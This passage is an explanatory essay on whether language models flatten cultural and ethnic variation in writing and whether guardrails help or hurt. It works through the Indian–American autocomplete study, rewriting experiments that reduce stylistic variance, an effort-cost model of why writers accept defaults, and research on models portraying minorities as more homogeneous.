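# Cultural and Ethnic Homogenisation in Language Model Speech, and Whether Guardrails Can Correct It

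## What could be flattened, and what a guardrail is

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text and generate new text. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use them to polish emails and draft essays, and researchers have begun to use them in place of human respondents in surveys and experiments. The charge of homogenisation is that their output varies less than the language of the people who would otherwise have written it, or of the people it stands in for.

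Cultural and ethnic homogenisation is the part of the criticism that concerns groups. A Nigerian office worker may paste an email into a chatbot and get back one that sounds American. A novelist may ask for dialogue from several Black characters and find that they all sound the same. "Speech" here mostly means writing, since that is what chatbots mostly produce.

Scholars of globalisation used the term "cultural homogenisation" before language models existed, to describe the spread of shared goods, customs and ideas that replace local ones. They learned to treat whether this was happening and whether it was bad as separate questions. With language models there is a further question, because developers can limit what a model writes. A guardrail is any device that does this by applying a rule, and researchers disagree about whether guardrails reduce homogenisation or add to it.

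### How a group shows in speech

An Indian professional might write "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest." A language model changes this to "Please complete the task & respond promptly." *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) gives this example in its study of what happens to regional English when a model improves it. The request stays the same, but "kindly" in Indian English shows respect to someone more senior, which "please" does not, and "do the needful" is a standard Indian phrase for doing whatever the situation requires.

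These markers can be lexical, syntactic or pragmatic. Lexical markers are words that belong to one community's English, such as the Indian "prepone" (to bring forward) or the Singaporean "chope" (to reserve a seat). Syntactic markers are grammatical constructions such as "discuss about". Pragmatic markers convey politeness and social position. For example, the Singaporean particle "lah" adjusts how assertive a sentence sounds, and "my dear" in Nigerian English signals solidarity. Navneet and colleagues compiled 108 markers for the three countries and acknowledge that the list is a sample, since India alone has several Englishes. Erasure is the loss of such words, grammar, references or politeness forms from a text.

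A variety, or dialect, is a form of a language that a community shares. African American English (AAE) is the rule-governed variety that many, but not all, Black Americans use. The *Survey chapter* on AAE in APiCS Online, an atlas of pidgin and creole languages, gives the meaning of "Sue be singing" as "Sue usually sings", which can be true even when she isn't singing. With stress on "BIN", "Sue BIN singing" can mean that she started singing a long time ago and still is. Janice Jackson, a researcher on children's language, showed five- and six-year-olds a drawing in which Elmo eats cookies while Cookie Monster, who usually eats them, eats nothing. When she asked who *is* eating cookies, speakers of AAE and of standard English both answered Elmo. When she asked who *be* eating cookies, most of the AAE speakers chose Cookie Monster. A writing tool that changes this "be" to "is" therefore changes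 the sentence's meaning.

AAE also varies by place and by speaker. In southwest Louisiana it may share patterns with Louisiana Creole that speakers elsewhere do not use. Some people grow up with AAE, while others use it only in certain close networks.

Grammar and idiom are the easiest markers to count, but *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022), a survey of culture in natural language processing, identifies three other ways in which cultures differ. The first is common ground, the knowledge and categories that speakers take for granted. The Danish word "kop", for example, can mean either a cup or a mug in English. The second is what people care to talk about. Beer reviews are popular test material in the field, but they mean little where nobody drinks beer. The third is values, which shape what counts as normal or offensive. The same intention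 can also require different grammatical forms. A Polish speaker can politely offer help with an imperative, but an English speaker would find that rude and expect a question. A model could therefore keep every "lah" and "kindly" and still write as though all its readers shared one culture.

### Culture, nationality and ethnicity

Nationality is membership of a state. Ethnicity is membership of a group that shares, or believes it shares, descent and history, and often a language or religion. Culture is harder to define, but Hershcovich and colleagues describe it as the way of life of a group of people, including their beliefs and how they use language.

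People who share one of these often differ in another. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which might come from a doctor in Madrid, a patient in Buenos Aires or a village health worker in Oaxaca, Mexico. They share most of a language but differ in their beliefs about health and in the care they can get. The Nordic countries, by contrast, have a fairly uniform culture but several languages. Two Black Americans can share a nationality and an ethnicity while only one of them speaks AAE.

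Researchers nevertheless use one of these as a proxy for another, partly because every text comes in some language, whereas information about the writer's beliefs or surroundings is often missing. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of the field, lists twelve kinds of proxy, divided into demographic ones (ethnicity, religion, region, class, language) and semantic ones (food, kinship terms, etiquette). A study of festivals in Indonesia uses one proxy of each type.

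Tests of cultural ability can miss this flattening. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, examined 20 standard tests and found designers equating countries with cultures and treating single annotators as representatives of a whole people. They point out that anthropologists long ago stopped seeing culture as a list of traits and now study it as something people do, and argue over, in particular situations. *CultureMINE* (2026), another survey, warns that such proxies can hide the diversity inside a group. For example, a test that stores one correct "Indian" answer cannot detect that a model treats all Indians as alike, because the test makes the same assumption.

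### Where each guardrail sits

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes a huge collection of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts the next word well. It learns Nigerian English from examples in that collection, not from rules entered by hand. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a review of research on variation in model output, notes that dialects are underrepresented in pre-training text. A data filter removes text before the model learns from it. The simplest kind deletes pages that contain words from a banned list, which can remove a lot of writing by and about minorities along with the abuse.

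In post-training, the next stage, developers show the model sample answers to imitate. They also collect people's judgements of which of two answers is better, train a separate "reward model" to predict those judgements, and adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Trained refusal comes from this stage. After enough examples of declined requests, the model declines similar ones, though it contains no list defining which requests count as similar.

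Many companies now also publish a written policy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes one in which every instruction has a level of authority. Users and developers cannot override hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb, but they can override defaults. For example, a user who asks for a roast should generally get one, despite a lower-ranking policy against abuse. Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is a "constitution". *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company uses it directly in training, to produce artificial examples and to rank responses, and has moved from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles, while keeping a few hard bans. A policy used this way affects conversations through the habits the model learned in training.

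After deployment, the company that runs a chatbot can place a standing instruction before every conversation, such as not to mention anyone's ethnicity unless the user does. It can also instruct the chatbot to preserve regional expressions, or to answer as a person of a stated nationality, ethnicity or other identity. This last kind of instruction, called a persona prompt, requests a kind of content, whereas a guardrail would limit it.

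A guardian model is a separate model that checks what goes into or comes out of the main one. The one in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a confidence score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that older guardian models are not given the policy they enforce. Developers label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier learns from those labels what to flag, so changing the policy requires retraining. Newer guardian models, including the ones OpenAI released with that announcement, take the written policy as input along with the text to judge, so developers can revise the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better.

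A rule, in the strict sense, is a condition that a program checks in the same way every time. Banned-word lists are rules, and so are tools that force output to fit a fixed pattern of characters, a formal grammar or a closed set of options. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, describes such tools. Trained refusals and guardian models are not rules, and neither is a standing instruction, since a model's obedience to it is also learned. The literature uses the term loosely. *CONTROLNET* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides guardrails into "alignment-based" and "rule-based" but counts trained classifiers among the rule-based ones.

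A guardian model that reads a written policy is less rule-like than it appears. *LPG* (2026), a paper on making such models both fast and careful, reports that the accuracy of one fast policy-reading guard changed by up to 7.4 percentage points when the same policies were listed in a different order. The order doesn't change what the policies mean, so the guard was doing something other than applying them.

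Guardrails also have a mathematical limit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite text, a guard can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. A rule like "Never print this word" meets that condition, but "Do not stereotype" does not, because nobody has yet defined stereotyping exactly enough for an algorithm to settle each case. The theorem does not show how often an imperfect guard errs in practice, which is what matters for most purposes.

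### One word for several failures

Suppose researchers score a trait of speech, such as how formal a person's emails are, for four people in each of two groups. The scores are 2, 4, 6 and 8 in group A, and 4, 6, 8 and 10 in group B.

Within-group variation is how much members of one group differ from each other. The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean. Group A has a mean of 5, its members lie 3, 1, 1 and 3 away from it, and the squares 9, 1, 1 and 9 average 5. Group B, with a mean of 7, also has a variance of 5. Between-group difference is how far the groups' averages lie apart. Measured in the same way, each average is 1 away from the overall mean of 6, which gives a variance of 1. The two add up to the total:

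total variance = within-group variance + between-group variance = 5 + 1 = 6

Group membership thus explains one sixth of the variation, so the two groups still overlap a lot. The most formal member of A is more formal than half of B.

A model that writes for these eight people, or in their place, can go wrong in quite different ways.

| Pattern | Group A | Group B | Within-group variance | Between-group variance |
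|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speakers | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 8, 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Erasure | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Caricature | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Single default | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0 | 0 |

In erasure, individuals differ as much as before, but nothing in their writing reveals their group. In caricature, the groups differ more than real groups do, but everyone within a group writes alike. With a single default, everyone writes alike regardless of group. Researchers call all three homogenisation, but evidence of one is not evidence of the others. The overall mean is 6 in every row, so comparing averages would detect none of them. Total variance is 9 for the caricature, which is higher than for the real speakers, so by that measure the caricature would appear more diverse.

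Homogeneity bias, the tendency to portray some groups' members as more alike than other groups' members, is a separate kind of flattening. If group A stays as it was and every member of B is given a 7, both averages and the gap between them are correct, but only the members of A still differ from one another.

Applying a rule against marking ethnicity to the caricature closes the gap between 3 and 9. Since each group had only one value, everyone ends up on the same one, and the output moves from the third row of the table to the fourth. The rule has worked as its drafters intended. But while a prohibition can remove the 9, it cannot supply the 5 that the model would need to match real speakers, who differ a little between groups and a lot within them.

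A filter that examines one text at a time also cannot detect flattening, which appears only across a collection of outputs, and most guardrails never examine a collection. A score of 3 lies within the real range of group A, 9 lies within that of group B, and 6 occurs in both, so no single output is wrong.

The default may also be closer to one group's average than the other's. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), a study of models that play members of social groups, cautions that a prompt for an unspecified "person" does not produce a neutral one, since models lean towards Western, white and masculine perspectives. If the default were 5, group A would lose its variety but keep its average, and group B would lose both.

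The same model can be guilty of both erasure or a single default and caricature, depending on the prompt. Dhingra describes models that converge on majority identities when the prompt leaves identity open and fall back on stereotypes when it names a minority. (Dhingra uses "erasure" for the disappearance of whole groups from output, a wider sense than the loss of markers.) In an example from Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4 stayed on the topic of computers and electronics when answering as "a person", but turned to identity and activism when answering as a nonbinary person. Because a persona may properly affect an answer, Cheng and colleagues reserve the word caricature for output that both singles a group out and exaggerates what distinguishes it. Caricature can even change the language of the output. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had five models write self-descriptions and short biographies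 for invented people, and up to 10.5% of those for Hispanic personas were in a language other than English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group.

The form of the cue seems to matter as well as its content. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) found that homogenisation rates across its seven models averaged 66.2% when the prompt gave an explicit profile of the user and 43.8% when the information came through dialogue. According to the paper, this is because a short label can trigger a group prototype, whereas a conversation also contains evidence about the individual.

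Some uniformity is desirable. A question about the capital of France should get the same answer whoever asks it, and a model should refuse to help with a weapon however the user phrases the request. Dhingra argues that safety work rewards the kind of consistency that fair representation penalises, so training for one can damage the other.

### Measuring likeness

Formality scores are easy to invent and laborious to collect, so many studies use embedding similarity instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, by which a model represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The common score for two lists **a** and **b** is the cosine similarity:

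similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (‖**a**‖ ‖**b**‖)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by their lengths as vectors, so only direction counts. For the two-number lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the score is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. To measure how alike a model's portrayals of a group are, a researcher can embed them all, score every pair and average the scores.

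The similarity score mostly tracks meaning, so it is a poor measure of style. Navneet and colleagues used it to check that rewritten emails still meant the same thing. In their data, as the share of erased markers rose from none to a fifth, predicted similarity fell only from 0.748 to 0.730, a change few readers would notice in a results table. A study that relied on embeddings alone could therefore miss the removal of markers such as "kindly", even if every instance were gone.

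A similarity score of 0.8 also doesn't show by itself that a model's output is too uniform, because texts on the same topic or in the same genre resemble each other whoever writes them. The score has to be compared with a baseline, such as the similarity of human texts written for the same task. Researchers disagree about which baseline is best. Cheng and colleagues compare a persona's answers with the same model's answers for an unspecified person, which measures how far the label shifts the output but not whether real members of the group differ that much.

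*Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the associations that people and a GPT model gave to unfamiliar stimuli, measuring similarity by embeddings and by word overlap. The model's answers for two different social groups were nearly as similar as its answers within one group. The human groups hardly differed on this task either, so the model got the between-group pattern right rather than erasing a difference. Its error was within the groups, where its answers were significantly more alike than those of real people in every domain tested.

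## The case that AI writing help erases cultural ways of writing

Critics of AI writing help argue that people who write with a model drift toward one style, and that those whose writing is furthest from the model's default lose the most. This can happen without anyone intending it, as millions of people ask for a clearer email, like the result and send it. Yalda Daryani, a doctoral student in social psychology at the University of Southern California, says in USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* that AI is "deciding what sounds polite, what sounds clear", and that people may all end up sounding very alike.

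*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025), a review of research from several fields, attributes the drift towards uniform writing to the way developers build models. A model that learns to predict the next word favours common continuations over rare ones, and post-training on people's preferences narrows its style further. What counts as common depends on the training text, which overrepresents English speakers from wealthy countries, so the style on which everyone converges leans towards theirs. Sourati and colleagues also expect the drift to reinforce itself, because people pick up the model's phrasing and publish text that contains it, and developers train the next model on that text. Even people who never use a chatbot may adapt, because they tend to match the tone of the messages they receive. Voice assistants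 have also led some users to soften their accents.

Individual texts are enough to show that a model can strip regional markers from Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English, or correct African American English without telling the writer. The claim that writers drift closer together is harder to test, because it requires comparing how much whole groups of writers differ with and without the tool.

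### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether AI writing help erases cultural ways of writing. They studied 118 people, 60 in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their country, and presented the results in 2025 at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers. Each participant wrote four English texts of at least 50 words: one each about a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, and a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The topics follow the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's model of culture as an onion, with outer layers that outsiders can see, such as food, and a core of values that even insiders may not notice.

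An autocomplete tool helped 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, while 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote alone. Whenever a writer with the tool paused for a tenth of a second, it showed a suggestion of up to ten words in grey. The writer could press Tab to accept it or keep typing. The suggestions came from GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model at the time. It dates from May 2024 and is now well behind current models.

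The researchers did not tell the model where a writer lived. In a trial run, they added an instruction to give American suggestions, but it made little difference. With or without the instruction, the model defaulted to Western suggestions and switched to Indian ones once the text before the cursor supplied an Indian context.

Indians relied on the tool more than Americans did. They accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average task, against 19% for Americans, and the model's words made up 53% of their finished texts, against 42%. Both groups worked faster with the tool. The average time per text fell by 35% for Indians, from 278 to 180 seconds, and by 30% for Americans, from 232 to 161 seconds. The difference between those reductions was not statistically significant.

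Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans gained more from the tool, but their evidence is thin. They divided writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted, and Indians scored lower. But writing speed includes the speed a writer would have had without help, so people who accept more suggestions tend to score worse even if each suggestion saves them just as much time. The researchers also report that Indians altered an accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%, and they take this as a sign that the suggestions suited Indians less. With only 144 Indian tasks and 116 American ones, chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

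### How the texts converged

The evidence on style is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues computed an embedding for each text and compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic. The average similarity was 0.48 among people who wrote alone and 0.54 among those who used the AI tool. Texts by people from the same country also became more alike, but by less. Differences shrank both between and within countries, so the result is a step toward a single default rather than purely the erasure of cultural differences.

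The significance tests overstate how certain these changes are, because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent observations when only 118 people wrote the texts. This problem does not affect the size of the changes.

The rise in similarity could come from a change in either group's writing, so the researchers compared tool users in each country with unaided writers in the other. The tool brought Indians' writing closer to that of unaided Americans by 0.22 standard deviations, and Americans' writing closer to that of unaided Indians by 0.12. Both shifts are small, but the first is nearly twice the second, which fits the claim that the tool's default is Western.

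They also trained a simple classifier to guess a writer's country from the embedding. It was right for 90.6% of unaided texts and 83.5% of assisted ones, so it could still identify the writer's country in most assisted texts. Accuracy fell much further for the leave email, from 82.9% to 60%, where always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55%. Since the email doesn't ask about food or festivals, this suggests that the tool changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. However, this result comes from only 53 unaided emails and 65 assisted ones.

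Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence. A grammar checker found slightly fewer errors in the assisted texts from both countries, but the drop for Indians was not significant. Indians who wrote alone repeated words more than Americans who wrote alone, but this difference disappeared with the tool. A model can therefore make each person's vocabulary more varied while making two groups more alike.

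The researchers also looked for lost detail in the Indian texts. One participant who wrote about Diwali without the tool described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family, lighting earthen lamps and eating sweets for at least four days. Another, who used the tool, wrote of family gatherings, joyous celebrations and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". A participant writing about biryani without the tool mentioned the Malabar style, the nutmeg in the recipe, the raita, lemon pickle and date chutney served with it, and that the Mughals supposedly brought the dish to India, while one who used the tool praised its "rich flavors and spices".

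The contrast is less clear than Agarwal and colleagues suggest. Their AI-assisted Diwali text also mentions lamps, fireworks and painting the house to welcome prosperity, and their AI-assisted biryani text names the Hyderabadi version. Different people wrote the texts in each pair, and a few selected examples cannot show how often detail disappeared.

The tool's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival. None of the 24 Indians who wrote without the tool chose sushi, but three of the 36 who used it did. The share who chose Christmas hardly rose, from three of 24 without the tool to five of 36 with it. The share who wrote about an Indian public figure was 54% without the tool and 44% with it. These samples are too small to rule out chance, and Agarwal and colleagues draw only a tentative conclusion from them.

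The experiment is directly relevant to culture, but it used nationality as a proxy and did not compare ethnic groups within India or the United States. The Indian participants worked on an international online platform, so they may have been more used to American English than most Indians are. If so, the study could understate the effect.

### Writing since ChatGPT

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani also worked on a much larger study, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. It analysed over 880,000 texts from seven datasets. Some of the evidence is observational, from tracking what people published over the years, and some comes from experiments in which models rewrote existing texts.

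The observational evidence covers 318,490 short stories from a Reddit forum, 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers from the preprint server arXiv, and 379,583 articles from Patch, an American local news site. All three sets begin in January 2018, but the news articles end in November 2023 and the others in November 2024. The researchers calculated five measures of complexity for each text, such as the share of distinct words and the average distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they then calculated the variance of each measure across the texts and averaged the five variances.

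After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, this variance fell in all three sources. In the abstracts it was already falling, and the rate of decline nearly tripled. In the stories it began to decline steadily, with no sudden change at the launch. In the news articles it dropped sharply at the launch, and the further decline that followed was barely significant.

To connect the decline with AI, the researchers ran a detector that flags text as machine-written when its wording is unusually predictable. They then tested whether the share of flagged texts in earlier months improved forecasts of the variance based on past variance alone. It did for the stories and abstracts but not for the news articles, possibly because editors enforce a house style anyway. The test for the stories used 20 earlier months from a series of only 83, which leaves little data to check the forecast against. A successful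 forecast also does not prove that AI caused the decline, since something else that changed over the same period could have affected both the share of flagged texts and the variance.

The study summarised for journalists in Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) found that the variance in the complexity of language fell, while average scores on the five complexity measures rose. People were writing more alike, and at a higher level on these measures. The summary incorrectly states that heavier use of models reduced complexity itself.

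None of this evidence identifies the writers' cultural or ethnic backgrounds. The variance could have fallen because different groups began to write more alike, because members of the same group did, or because the mix of people posting changed.

### What rewriting removes

To test causation experimentally, the researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, all from 2024 or earlier, rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The instructions were neutral, such as to rephrase the text or to use the best syntax and grammar. The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning, and 87% scored above 0.95 for similarity to the original. The variance of complexity changed as follows (percentages calculated from the variances in the paper).

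| Model | Instruction | Abstracts | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro | Improve syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Improve syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Improve syntax and grammar | +23% (not significant) | −24% |

Sourati and colleagues summarise these results as a significant fall in variance of 21 to 50%, although one significant fall was only 18%. Variance is in squared units, so a fall of 21 to 50% means that the typical distance from the average shrank by 11 to 29%. The one increase shows that the effect depends on the model, the instruction and the kind of text. But the fall was significant in ten of the twelve cases, and only the rewriting can explain it, because the same texts were compared before and after.

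A further experiment tested whether a rewritten text still gives clues about its author. The researchers used speeches by members of the US Congress, essays by psychology students, reactions to news articles and Facebook posts, all by people whose traits they knew from records or questionnaires. They trained classifiers to predict those traits from the original texts, then ran them on the rewrites. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of a classifier's guesses that are right with the share of actual cases it finds. A score of 1 means perfect prediction.

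| Trait | Original text | Rewritten text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |

The rewriting removed almost all signs of the writers' age but left some signs of their other traits. After rewriting, the classifiers also more often misjudged writers as older, male, Democratic and less empathetic. If the rewriting had only added noise, these errors should have been more evenly balanced.

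Some of the loss may come from the classifiers, which learned only from original texts and so could miss clues that the rewriting had changed in form but not removed. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate classifier on the assisted texts. But Sourati and colleagues also checked individual clues and found that some, though not all, had disappeared. In the originals, for example, women used more negative-emotion words and more social words than men did. After rewriting, only the difference in social words was still significant.

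Neither ethnicity nor culture is among the six traits. If rewriting blurs age, gender and party, it probably blurs ethnicity too, but that is an inference. The fall in variance is even weaker evidence about groups. In the earlier example of two groups of four people, erasing the difference between the groups would have lowered the total variance by only 17%. A fall of 50% could come mostly from individuals becoming more like others in their own group. These experiments establish that rewriting makes style more uniform, but the small experiment with Indian and American writers is more relevant to the cultural claim.

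### Why a writer would settle for the default

In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) use a mathematical model to explain why writers might accept text that doesn't sound like them, even though they can reject it or ask for something different. Telling an AI what you want takes effort, and past a certain point the improvement isn't worth it. In their model, the outputs converge even though the AI makes no mistakes and users know exactly what to expect from it.

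Suppose that a style is a point on a line, that the AI's default is at 0, and that people's preferred styles have a standard deviation of 1. A writer whose preferred style is θ sends the AI an imprecise message about it. The AI returns a weighted average of the message and its default, with a weight of *w* on the default. The writer chooses how precise to be, and so determines *w*, by minimising

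total cost = *w*(1 − *w*) + *w*²θ² − ½λ ln *w*

The first two terms give the expected squared distance between what the writer wanted and what the AI returns, which comes partly from the imprecision of the message and partly from the AI's pull toward the default. The last term is the writer's effort, weighted by λ. When *w* is 1, the writer says nothing, makes no effort and gets the default. As *w* approaches 0, the result approaches exactly what the writer wanted, but the effort grows without limit.

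When λ is 1, a writer at 0.8 who accepts the default has a loss of 0.8² = 0.64. Explaining enough to halve the default's weight would give a loss of 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.35 = 0.76, and no amount of explaining brings the loss below 0.64, so this writer accepts the default. For a writer at 2, accepting the default would give a loss of 4. This writer does best by explaining until *w* is about 0.22, which gives a loss of 0.17 + 0.19 + 0.76 = 1.12 and a result of 1.57 on average. Castro and colleagues also let people write without the AI at a fixed loss, here 1.4.

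| Preferred style | Best choice | Average result | Squared error | Effort | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Accept the default | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | Accept the default | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 2 | Explain | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 5 | Write alone | 5 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

The table complicates the claim that writers furthest from the default lose most. Their total burden is the highest, but it takes the form of effort, and they keep much or all of their style. Text changes most for moderately unusual writers, like the one at 0.8, because the default is just close enough for them to accept. If explaining took a quarter of the effort, that writer would explain too, and the result would average 0.69.

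The basic version of the model puts the default at the population's average and has no cultural groups. Castro and colleagues also consider an AI whose default leans to one side, as GPT-4o's leaned toward Western examples. Writers then fare worse the further they are from the default. They prove that a small lean barely changes how writers fare on average, because the people it moves toward gain about as much as the others lose. A company that tracked only average satisfaction could therefore miss a cultural lean, even as it shifted what users wrote.

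This account fits autocomplete well. Agarwal and colleagues' participants could not instruct the model, so they could steer it only by typing. When Indians began typing an Indian celebrity's name, the tool often kept suggesting Western names until they had typed more. The account fits less well with the finding that Indians relied on suggestions more than Americans did, since it implies that writers further from the default should put in more effort of their own. One possible reason is that English is an additional language for most Indians, which makes writing without help harder.

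Castro and colleagues also model the feedback loop that critics fear, using each round of outputs as the next AI's estimate of what people want. Every output eventually becomes identical if everyone uses the AI, people give effort the same weight in every round, and all preferences lie within a fixed distance of the average. This never happens if people can still write without the AI using a finite amount of effort. As the AI's outputs become less varied, the people with the most unusual preferences stop using it, and their own writing brings variety back into the training data. In simulations where everyone used the AI, adding a little human writing to each round also helped, but who wrote it mattered more than how much was added. Writing from the most unusual 1% of people kept the variance at 0.57, while writing from the most typical 50% kept it at only 0.05.

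These results depend on assuming that writers prefer the style they would use without AI. Someone who uses a chatbot to sound more American wants that drift. Neither Agarwal and colleagues nor Sourati and colleagues asked people how they wanted to sound.

### The value of a shared style

A common style has good points. A reader in Toronto may not know what "do the needful" means, and more familiar wording avoids the misunderstanding. In their review, Sourati and colleagues accept that models' influence on everyday writing is "not inherently negative", because models can make communication more efficient and more positive in tone, particularly in formal settings. According to USC Dornsife, Daryani's team also accepts that models can help people communicate more clearly.

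A common style can also shield a writer from prejudice. A recruiter who looks down on nonstandard English can't hold it against an applicant who writes in standard English. In their study of rewriting, Sourati and colleagues describe the clues to identity in a text as double-edged, because losing them makes discrimination and surveillance harder but also deprives researchers and clinicians of useful information.

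But this protection works by hiding the writer's background, and doesn't change the recruiter's prejudice. It may also make things worse for people who keep writing in their own way, because they stand out more as other applicants submit standard prose. Sourati and colleagues warn that employers may favour applicants whose AI-assisted writing meets their expectations over those whose writing is more distinctive and less polished.

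Whether a style aids understanding also depends on the reader. The boss who receives an Indian employee's request for leave is probably Indian too. Agarwal and colleagues point out that suggestions from a Western-leaning model may encourage a direct and informal tone, which can cause conflict with superiors where people expect formal language as a sign of respect. A writer who knows both styles can choose between them, but an autocomplete tool that suggests only one makes the other slower to write.

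## The case that models portray members of ethnic minorities as too alike

Language models also write about people, and sometimes as them. Novelists ask models for characters, companies for imaginary customers, and social scientists for "silicon samples", simulated respondents that answer a survey in place of real ones. Critics argue that models show homogeneity bias, meaning that they give members of ethnic minorities a narrower range of lives and opinions than they give the majority.

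This claim is easily confused with a broader one, that simulated people in every group vary less than real people do. The evidence for the broader claim is much stronger.

### The same bias in people

People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. In a 1982 experiment by the psychologists Bernadette Park and Myron Rothbart, 90 members of sororities (women's student societies) judged how alike the members were in their own sorority and in two others. All 90 thought their own was the most varied. The bias also appears between men and women, who meet all the time, so unfamiliarity doesn't seem to be the reason for it.

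A group's status also affects how varied its members seem. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) review research in which members of dominant groups saw outsiders as more alike, as expected, but members of subordinate groups saw their own group as more alike, so both saw the dominant group as more varied. Brauer (2001) notes that high-status people show the bias towards seeing outsiders as alike more strongly in most studies, but less strongly in some. Status also seems to have an effect independent of power. In *Separating Status from Power as an Antecedent of Intergroup Perception*, Boldry and Gaertner (2006) gave groups equal power and found that their status still affected how varied they seemed.

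The perception that members of less powerful groups are more alike may be partly accurate. Guinote, Judd and Brauer (2002), in *Effects of Power on Perceived and Objective Group Variability*, ran two studies to find out whether power changes how people see groups or how groups behave. Their results supported the second explanation, as the more powerful groups did vary more. In a later review, Brauer and Bourhis (2006) conclude that observers exaggerate a real difference. This research concerned power rather than ethnicity, but it complicates the case against language models. If a model portrays White Americans as more varied than Black Americans, it could be inventing, exaggerating or accurately reporting a difference, and only a comparison with real people can settle which.

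According to the research that Lee and colleagues review, people who see a group as more varied stereotype and discriminate against its members less. *Inducing perceived group variability triggers the incorporation of counter-stereotypic information* adds that it may be easier to convince people that a group's members differ than to talk them out of a belief about the group as a whole.

### Thirty-word stories about eight groups

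Lee and colleagues tested whether a language model has this bias. In July 2023, they had GPT-3.5 write texts of about 30 words on African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women. The texts came in 13 formats, including biographies, social media profiles and horror stories. They collected 500 texts for each combination of group and format, 52,000 in all, and computed an embedding for each text. They compared every text with the other 499 from the same prompt, which produced almost 13 million similarity scores.

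Texts about each minority were more alike than texts about White Americans. The first two columns of figures below give this gap in standard deviations of the similarity scores. The other columns cover the texts' topics.

| Group | Gap in similarity | Gap when told to avoid hardship | Texts mainly about hardship | Texts on the group's five commonest topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 0.33 | 0.15 | 42% | 68% |
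| Asian Americans | 0.31 | 0.16 | 26% | 57% |
| Hispanic Americans | 0.18 | 0.30 | 19% | 54% |
| White Americans | (baseline) | (baseline) | 4% | 70% |

A gap of 0.33 is modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, two random texts about African Americans will be more similar to each other than two random texts about White Americans about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. For Hispanic Americans the figure is about 55%. Nobody would notice this from a few stories, but a model that writes millions of them could give readers a narrower picture of one group than of another. The gap between women and men was only 0.037, too small to matter much.

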